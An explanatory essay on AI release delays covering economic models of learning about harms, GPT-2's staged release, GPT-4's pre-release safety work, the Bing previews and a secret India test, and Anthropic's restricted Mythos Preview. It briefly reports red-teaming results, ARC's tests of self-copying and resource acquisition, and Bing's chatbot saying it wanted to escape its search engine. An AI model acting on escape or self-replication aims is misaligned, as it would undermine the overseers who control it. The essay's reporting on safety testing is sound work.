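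The example gives little reason to delay a release by a few months. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated risk falls from 20% to about 8%, but after six months it falls only to 19.6%. A developer that tests a model intensively may learn much faster, but it then has to rely on the tests to justify the delay.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that society learns differently. The model has two periods, and in each a planner who wants the best for society chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so the harm cannot be discovered in that period without some adoption.

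The difference fits into one formula. Let p be the initial probability that AI is harmful and x the share that adopts it in the first period. If no harm appears, the new probability is:

p(1 − x) / (p(1 − x) + 1 − p)

Gans represents Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption by replacing x with a fixed number, so that the planner learns just as much with no adoption at all. Gans calls this "lab learning". Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, and suggest that later work examine trying the technology in a few sectors.

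The best choice depends on how the planner learns, as an example with invented numbers shows. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4, and the planner gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. At a 26% risk of harm, the expected damage is 1.04, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt AI. If the planner learns from use and can reverse the decision, the best choice is to adopt AI everywhere at once. This loses 0.04 on average in the first period, but it reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, and the planner has a 74% chance of being able to keep using it safely. The expected total gain is about 0.63. With lab learning, the planner would do better to wait for the laboratory's result.

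Reversibility matters too. If the planner could never undo adoption, the best share to adopt in the first period would be about 47%, enough to learn something without committing the whole economy. At a 20% risk, where the benefits outweigh the expected damage from the start, the planner would hold adoption to about 69% instead of adopting everywhere. Gans summarises how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period:

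| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a planner who expects the benefits to exceed the damage. The summary in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* states that when only real use can reveal harm, "there is no reason to delay". This is stronger than the finding, since the table doesn't support it for an optimist who can't reverse the decision.

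Gans's argument supports early hosted access much better than early release of the weights, because hosted access is closer to the reversible case and open weights are closer to the irreversible one. The developer can withdraw a hosted model to stop further harm, but that does not help people who have already been defrauded with it.

Each assumption about learning is probably right for some harms. A laboratory can test whether a model will help with a known kind of attack, but it has a much harder time predicting how students will change their study habits or how a recommendation system will affect people once everyone is using it. Gans gives education and social media as examples of areas where harms depend on how people respond.

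### Testing on a few users first

A developer can test a model on a limited group of users before releasing it to everyone. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) calculate how large that group should be. In their model, the probability that a test reveals useful information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of test users, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and α is a number below 1 that determines how informative small tests are. If α were 0.5, the probability would be 0.1 for a test with 1% of the necessary users and 0.5 for a test with 25% of them.

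The best mathematical argument for releasing in stages is that the developer learns the most from the first few users. This argument only works if the developer can withdraw the model afterwards, because otherwise the information would come too late to be useful.

Guerreiro and colleagues model unregulated developers who bear only part of the harm their systems cause to others and are more optimistic than the rest of society. These developers test on more people than they should and sometimes release systems that do more harm than good. A tax on expected harm would not fully correct this because the regulator can't observe what a developer believes. The researchers recommend that a regulator decide whether a system needs a limited trial and, if so, use the results to approve or withdraw it.

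Guerreiro and colleagues give Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as an example of such a trial, while Landolt and colleagues treat it as a head start for defenders. These purposes call for different participants. Software maintainers are the right people to patch flaws, but they probably won't use a model as the general public would, so they may reveal little about public misuse. This problem can't arise in Guerreiro and colleagues' mathematical model because all households in it are identical, so any group of users is as informative as another.

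In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from both use and the passage of time. Some side effects may appear only after many people have used a technology for long enough, so a brief large release and a long small one could both fail to reveal them. They propose an adaptive speed limit, under which a regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what the company wants. They don't say how high the cap should be for any real system.

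An extension of the model covers safety work during a delay. A dangerous technology can become safe at some rate, which may be lower once the technology is widely used. This gives a second reason to move slowly at first. But the rate represents research, new laws and repairs that somebody has to carry out, so it would be zero for a developer that merely waits.

### Harm before release

None of these models includes harm that a developer does before it decides when to release a system. Commey starts with a laboratory that already has the AI model. In the economic models, a technology does no damage until someone adopts it. Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest, because scaling up in their model can mean development as well as deployment, but they have no separate term for harm that a developer has done before it considers a release.

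The downsides of training a model, such as copying people's work and using electricity, are the same whether the developer releases the finished model today, next year or never. They would therefore cancel out of any comparison between release dates.

Internal use of a model can cause new harm while its public release is delayed. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, withholding a model from both sides leaves the world as it would be if the laboratory had never built it. But Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face identified the main driver as a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a longer wait before public release would not have prevented the break-in.

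## The GPT-2 release of 2019 and its published results

OpenAI took nine months in 2019 to release GPT-2 in full, and published much of what it and its partners learned in that time. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described the delay as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening line, the model could continue in coherent prose for a page or more, which was remarkable at the time. But it sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

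### Four sizes in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2 and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it did so because it feared that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it listed fake news, impersonation, abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but set no date for a full release.

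OpenAI announced its plan for a staged release in May. Between releases, people would have time to study the models, discuss what they might mean for society and assess the effects of each release. OpenAI would use what it learned from the smaller models to decide whether to release the larger ones. It also considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size of model, how soon others would publish similar models, and how strong the demand was for beneficial uses.

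| Date in 2019 | Parameters (weights) | Share of full size | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; the two largest models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

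Older articles give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, the figures that OpenAI used at first.

Each stage lasted two to four months, long enough for serious research. By August, OpenAI had four outside partners. Cornell University was studying whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon was working on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was retrained on a specialised subject.

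### Would people believe it?

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person had generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically chosen some to show. The 72% therefore measures what a person can do with GPT-2, and unselected output would probably have done worse.

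When OpenAI released the third model, it said that such results had made it more cautious about releasing language models. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use by then and had seen several good uses, including code completion and help with grammar.

The Cornell researchers also found that people gave text from the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said in November that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the full model.

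This is the clearest example of staging working as OpenAI intended, since a comparison with a model that was already public informed the decision about the next one. The scores also suggest that the August release mattered more than the November one, because credibility rose by 0.65 points between the second and third models and only 0.19 between the third and fourth. But credibility is only one part of the risk. A larger model might also make a campaign cheaper by needing fewer attempts to produce a usable article, which the scores don't measure.

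### Could software detect it?

In August, OpenAI estimated that existing detection methods had accuracy in the low to mid-90s, and that a system in real use would need between 99.9% and 99.99%. For example, if a website received 10,000 articles, 100 of them from GPT-2, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 95 of the GPT-2 articles but also flag 495 that people wrote. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

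The detector that OpenAI released in November, after nine months of staged release, caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone and recommended combining the detector with human judgement, public education and information about where a text came from. It also said that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

Larger models wrote text that was harder to detect, but training a detector on their text made it more accurate. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who helped build a copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. This is only partly right, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, including the full model, so outsiders could train detectors on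 its text without having its weights. But they couldn't retrain the full model to see whether its text became harder to detect, and OpenAI had found that such retraining made detectors less accurate.

### Extremism, bias and observed misuse

The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. Software was poor at identifying this text, though its results could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that extremists could use GPT-2 to generate propaganda, but not that any had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

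OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plans. It published the Middlebury finding alongside the full model, so it evidently didn't consider the finding serious enough to stop the release. OpenAI never specified what kind of finding would have stopped it.

The tests for bias were less developed. OpenAI tested GPT-2 in-house for gender, racial and religious bias, and described the work as qualitative and not comprehensive. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports one result, that GPT-2 tended to associate men with the word "criminal". OpenAI used its findings to write a model card, a short document that warns users about a model's limits. The November announcement reports no bias results from the partners at Oregon or Texas. It also reports no change to make the model less biased, although biased language was one of the original reasons for withholding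 GPT-2.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found discussions of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that misuse was rare, because anyone could download the smaller models and run them privately. OpenAI could see only what people published or reported to it, and a competent spammer would do neither. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

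### Students build their own

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the work took about 200 hours, €600 to €800, and a large amount of free computing from Google. He said he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

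Leahy's copy was much worse than the original. With OpenAI's help, he compared the two on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He wrote in his *Addendum* that his model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, although he thought he knew how to fix it. He decided not to release it because he had come to believe that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when a particular model is harmless.

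The next attempt to reproduce GPT-2 succeeded in August, when two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy that anyone could download, shortly after OpenAI released its third GPT-2 model. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reported that the copy performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. The students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Google provided the computing, which they estimated at $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the mistaken assumption that GPT-2 was hard to reproduce.

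They also rebuilt the training data that OpenAI had withheld. Their version still had nearly 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that said they had replicated GPT-2. That number may be too high, because Leahy's experience showed that a model of the same size isn't necessarily as good. None of the groups had published a full-size copy when OpenAI made its August announcement, and some had chosen not to. Hugging Face decided not to release a large version, the team behind Grover staged its own release, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. The delay therefore worked for the first six months partly because other developers cooperated.

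In August 2019, two students released a model roughly equivalent to the one OpenAI was still withholding. Anyone with modest technical skill could download it, so the last stage of OpenAI's release can have delayed very few people. The first six months probably delayed casual users, who wouldn't have trained a model themselves, but would have done little to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group willing to spend $50,000 to train one.

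By November 2019, the delay in releasing GPT-2 was mainly a demonstration. OpenAI noted that others had released even larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

Withholding GPT-2 may even have encouraged people to copy it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, suspects that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had released the model immediately. He writes in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that people wanted to "prove us wrong". Leahy's ultimatum and the Brown students' subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fit this explanation. But other laboratories had good scientific and commercial reasons to build such models anyway, and nobody can know how many copies an immediate release would have prevented.

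Reproducing GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. Clark put the cost of training it at no more than $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes software that could train the smallest version in an hour and a half.

### The argument in 2019

Critics who called the decision a publicity stunt could point to how OpenAI announced it. The company had let journalists try the full model beforehand but had not given academics access, and alarming headlines followed. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* recounts that attention immediately went to the decision to withhold the model instead of the debate on AI ethics and fake text that OpenAI had probably hoped for. OpenAI also had reasons to want attention. VentureBeat noted in August that OpenAI had changed its nonprofit status in March and recently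 raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

After the headlines in February, OpenAI recruited four research partners, published their unwelcome findings and released the model on a schedule that outsiders could follow. It did not need to take these steps to get the headlines, so they count against the idea that it wanted only publicity. It may have wanted both publicity and caution, and the published record does not show how much each motive mattered.

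The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of GPT-2's dangers instead of a proper risk assessment and had prevented independent researchers from making their own. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the software's maker has patched it. With GPT-2, there was no maker to warn, no patch to wait for and no release date.

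The EFF was right that AI differs from computer security. A secret software flaw becomes much less dangerous once users have the patch, but there was no similar fix for the public's readiness to believe a fake article. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. It argues that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security, so AI researchers are right to think hard about what they publish.

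OpenAI met some of the EFF's other objections in May, when it introduced the stages and offered the larger models to partners. Lawfare credited this sharing with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives large institutions over small ones. But OpenAI chose the partners, so other researchers had to wait or build their own copy.

Researchers also disagreed about how dangerous GPT-2 was. "We're still very far away from the risks," Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia told Axios. Sam Bowman of New York University thought the compromise would slow research without making anyone safer in the long term. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pointed to social media companies, which had failed to consider how their products might change democracy. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless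 researchers consider how people will misuse their models.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, set out a case for releasing GPT-2 but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. A few days later, he told Axios that he thought OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it poorly.

Clark told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build far more powerful systems would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. This defence did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, largely agreed, saying that the staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had staged the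 release of Grover, applauded the attempt at a gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Etzioni's verdict has held up well. The procedure was worth trying, and other developers copied it within months. Santa Clara University's *Open Source AI* later turned the decision into an ethics exercise for students. But developers can rehearse a staged release without frightening publicity, and a warning that seems exaggerated may make people less willing to believe the next one.

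### How much harm did the delay prevent?

Nobody can say how the delay affected misuse, because OpenAI released GPT-2 only one way. To measure the effect, a researcher would need a similar model that its developer had released all at once, and a reliable count of misuse for both models.

The Brown copy comes closest to such a comparison. A model of similar quality was freely available for more than two months before the full release in November, and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. If withholding the full model had been preventing a lot of fake news, some sign of it should have appeared. This is weak evidence, since few people may have used the copy and OpenAI couldn't see private use, but it suggests that the last stage prevented little misuse.

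Later events suggest the same about the whole delay. Clark writes that every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI expected. He thinks OpenAI went wrong by imagining what a group as skilled as itself could do with GPT-2, when most people who misuse AI need something easy to use. He thinks the most disruptive use of language models by 2024 was probably producing low-quality content for money, which wasn't on the list. He also regrets that OpenAI ran so few experiments to support its warnings. For example, it had tested fake news but not impersonation.

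The original caution was still defensible, because OpenAI didn't know in February how people would use GPT-2, and a few months' delay was minor compared with the harm it feared. But the only benefit anyone can document is the research, which showed the public how credible the text was at three model sizes, how far detectors fell short, and that extremists could adapt the model.

In 2025, OpenAI described the staged release of GPT-2 as the product of an outdated view of AI progress. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected to that description. Since GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI had already been staging its releases mainly through hosted access instead of offering progressively larger models for download.

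## GPT-4 and the six months before its release

The best-known claim about a release delay concerns GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. The following month, in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that after the model finished training, the company spent "more than 6 months working across the organization to make it safer". It added that later models might need longer, and that longer delays would require global governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

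GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. OpenAI documented its work during this delay far better than Anthropic documented its delay of Claude. But some members of the public used versions of GPT-4 well before March, and the headline figures don't show how much safer the delay made the model.

### What OpenAI did

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to build automatic tests and retrain the model.

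The main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write good answers and rank the model's own answers, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. The developer then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. This left GPT-4 easy to trick and sometimes too cautious, so OpenAI added rewards based on written rules. A copy of GPT-4 sorted each answer into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe one. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

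OpenAI trained GPT-4 on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, to reduce how often it made up facts. It also had GPT-4 list the made-up facts in its own answers and rewrite the answers without them, repeating the process up to five times. To help its staff spot misuse, OpenAI trained classifiers, which are programs that sort text.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model, in November 2022, while it was still withholding GPT-4. Some of the safety work on GPT-4 therefore relied on data that OpenAI could collect only because it had released the weaker model.

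The system card also covers work done before the months between the end of training and release. OpenAI filtered erotic text out of the training data, which it must have done before training ended, and it tested some earlier versions for safety during training.

OpenAI used the six months for safety testing, but it wrote that it also waited because it worried about a race in which developers would lower their safety standards. It hired forecasters with good track records to estimate how the launch would affect such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it down, but OpenAI released the model without that extra delay.

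### What the testers found

Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the outside experts for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, had got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. OpenAI used findings like this to block such answers before the launch. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who examined cyberattacks on military systems, and other security testers found that the answers became considerably safer over the months.

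Other faults remained. Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, still found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups in later versions, and the model invented more names and events in Farsi than in English. OpenAI paid most of the interviewed testers about $100 an hour, which could have made them kinder to the company, but several openly criticised the model.

Outside experts did less testing than "six months" suggests. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, which for 50 people comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours, or at most about a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's staff did much more, but the system card doesn't give their hours.

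The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and it could not retrain the model for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody could reliably judge this risk in the released model until ARC had tested that version and retrained it for the task. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* quotes ARC calling its testing "insufficient for many reasons".

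OpenAI itself red-teamed the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. It had already tested several similar versions, so it did more testing than those four days suggest. Even so, outsiders did not have the full seven-month wait to test the model that the public would use.

### What the figures compare

OpenAI's post gave two results. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to produce factual content. On its product page, OpenAI says that both come from internal evaluations. The system card contains several more:

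| What OpenAI measured | Result for GPT-4 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to disallowed requests | 82% less likely | GPT-3.5 |
| Responses to sensitive requests, such as for medical advice, that follow OpenAI's policy | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on a set of test prompts | 0.73% against 6.48% | GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding invented facts in open questions | 19 percentage points better | GPT-3.5 |
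| Avoiding invented facts when working from a supplied text | 29 percentage points better | GPT-3.5 |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions | About 60% against 30% | An earlier version |

The 82% reduction is relative, so it could mean a fall in harmful answers from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. OpenAI used deliberately difficult prompts, so neither model's score measures how often ordinary users would get a harmful answer.

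GPT-3.5 is also the wrong baseline for judging the effect of the delay, because it is a less capable model that had already received safety training. Differences between the two models could come from GPT-4's greater ability to follow instructions, its training data or the work OpenAI did after August. To isolate the effect of that work, OpenAI would have to run the same tests on the August and March versions of GPT-4.

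The number of harmful answers the later work prevented depends on how GPT-4 behaved in August. As a made-up example, suppose GPT-3.5 answers 50 out of 100 disallowed requests and the released GPT-4 answers nine. If GPT-4 answered 20 in August, the later work prevented 11 harmful answers, and the rest of the improvement came with the new model. If it answered 60 in August, the later work prevented 51, more than the difference of 41 between the two models.

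OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 posed greater risks than previous models in some areas, including help with planning attacks and finding illegal goods. The comparison with GPT-3.5 could therefore understate the effect of the safety work. The system card compares early and final answers to the same prompts, but OpenAI states that it picked these examples to illustrate particular problems.

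TruthfulQA comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. OpenAI doesn't say which "earlier version" it means, but its chart shows GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback, so that is probably the comparison. The results suggest that this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on one test, but they don't show how long the training took or whether OpenAI could have done it in three months.

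OpenAI described the safeguards that came out of this work as "limited" and "brittle in some cases", and published instructions that still got the released model to produce bigoted text.

### Bing users had it first

In early February, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, opened a preview of the new chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. In the week of GPT-4's launch, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had run on an early version of the model for the previous five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

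OpenAI's claim is still roughly right about the timing, because early February was about six months after OpenAI began preparing GPT-4 for release. But the Bing users got an early version then, while OpenAI was still working on the one it would release in March.

The preview went badly. In a long exchange, the chatbot sent Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, messages saying it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called such behaviour "impossible to discover in the lab", according to another Fortune article (2023). Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, made a similar case for public testing that month, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

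Scott may have been right about the laboratory, but Microsoft also had warnings from outside it. A user in India had complained about the chatbot's behaviour months before Roose's exchange. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 with "earlier models", so the complaint alone doesn't establish which model was responsible. Still, a small trial had already turned up the kind of problem that embarrassed Microsoft in February.

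Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that putting the early model into Bing could produce "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. The warning supports OpenAI's account in one respect, since OpenAI evidently thought the early version needed more work. But OpenAI's caution could not protect users when a partner had the model and was free to release it.

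### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested in India a version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, and that he had heard the board hadn't approved the test. He said the board found out through reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider rollout.

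Microsoft first denied this. In the original version of the article, which NZ Herald carried, company spokesman Frank Shaw said that the India tests had used no OpenAI models. He reversed himself after publication. In the updated version, which JL (2024) reposted, he said that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4 (a flight is a trial on some of a product's users). Shaw also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, and said that it approved the test later.

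Microsoft confirmed the main facts in its second statement: people in India received output from an early GPT-4, and the review came afterwards. It did not confirm Kokotajlo's claim about how little the board did next.

OpenAI's own directors, a separate group from the joint safety board, apparently heard little about this. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman did not tell them about the India test, and in the winter of 2022 he told them that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, covered in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting.

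The India test appears to have been small, and nobody has reported that it hurt anyone. It matters because it happened in 2022, no more than a few months after training ended. A partner was showing an earlier version's output to people who didn't know they were testing it while OpenAI was still making the model safer for release, or even before that work began.

### From months to days

Testing times then became much shorter. Before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, testers compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. This was the first big test of a new protocol, and OpenAI had a voluntary commitment to the White House on safety testing that year. One person told the Post that the company had arranged the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

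A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he agreed that it was "not the best way to do it". The team had practised beforehand and had human evaluators waiting in several cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already examined. This was a sensible precaution, because a bad result could then change what OpenAI released without delaying the launch. But the advisers who had to interpret the results also had little time. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised more time in future.

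Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testing had shrunk from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testing for o3, a model due out that month, was given less than a week. The eight people also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested less advanced versions than the ones it released. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," a current tester said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

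OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

The reply about automation is plausible. Even for GPT-4, OpenAI built automatic tests to compare successive versions quickly. If a computer can repeat in hours what took people weeks, a shorter test period may involve no less testing. But automation helps most with dangers that already have tests, and much of the outside experts' contribution to GPT-4 was finding new dangers.

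One person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, Windows Central reports. Whether this is strong evidence against testing for only a week depends on why the discovery took so long. An expert who spread 20 hours of work evenly over six months would have done less than seven hours by the end of the second month, which a full-time tester would do on the first day. But if the expert needed a newer version of the model, or a tool that OpenAI connected to it later, extra hours in the first week would not have helped.

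GPT-4's six months and GPT-4o's one week also cover different things. The six months ran from the end of training to release and included retraining, while the week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. The testers' complaint is better evidence of a decline in testing time because they were comparing how long they had with each model.

### Testing times in 2026

Little is publicly known about how long developers test their models in 2026. News about testing has mostly concerned who gets access and when. In September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training as well as just before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Its November pilot programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces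 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

Governments can also decide how much time outside testers get. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then dropped the request in October. While the request stood, a developer that complied could have delayed a release by a year without giving the institute any time to test the model beforehand.

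If outsiders begin testing models during training, the time between the end of training and release will become an even worse measure of safety work. One developer could test a model for months during training and release it a week after training ends, while another could use a finished model internally for half a year and hardly test it. Brinton calculates in *If it's not safe for the public* that between late February and late September 2026, the models available to Anthropic's staff were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index.

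annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum that would apply before internal use too. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, then wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using that version for anything except safety testing. The fingerprint deals with a problem that arose with both GPT-4 and o3, where some testers had a different version from the one the public got. The proposal counts calendar days, but it also considers the alternative of making the developer wait until it has met some condition.

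Requiring a developer to meet a condition before release would be closer to what matters than requiring a 90-day wait, since a developer can wait 90 days without doing anything. But an auditor can easily check how many days have passed, and the number of days limits what the developer can have done. GPT-4's outside experts put in at most 2,000 hours. Fifty full-time testers could match that in a week, but in that time they could hardly find a fault, wait for the developer to retrain the model and test it again several times over. Faults that appear only when a model works on long tasks or builds up memories also take time to find, however many people are looking. A very short test period is therefore fairly good evidence that some of this work didn't happen, though a developer that tested for longer may not have done it either, so a long period is only weak evidence.

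## Limited access in 2026 and what defenders did with it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to organisations that build or protect important software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it before attackers had anything similar. The programme, Project Glasswing, helped Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws in its Firefox browser. It also found flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers could fix them.

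### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip makers Broadcom and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; Apple; Cisco; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

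Anthropic's reason was that the same skills would soon spread, possibly to developers who would not release them safely. It said Mythos Preview had, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers had patched it by the time of the announcement.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself public. It wanted to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and it planned to try these safeguards on a weaker model first. This condition for release was clearer than the one OpenAI had set for GPT-2, though Anthropic didn't specify how well the safeguards would have to perform.

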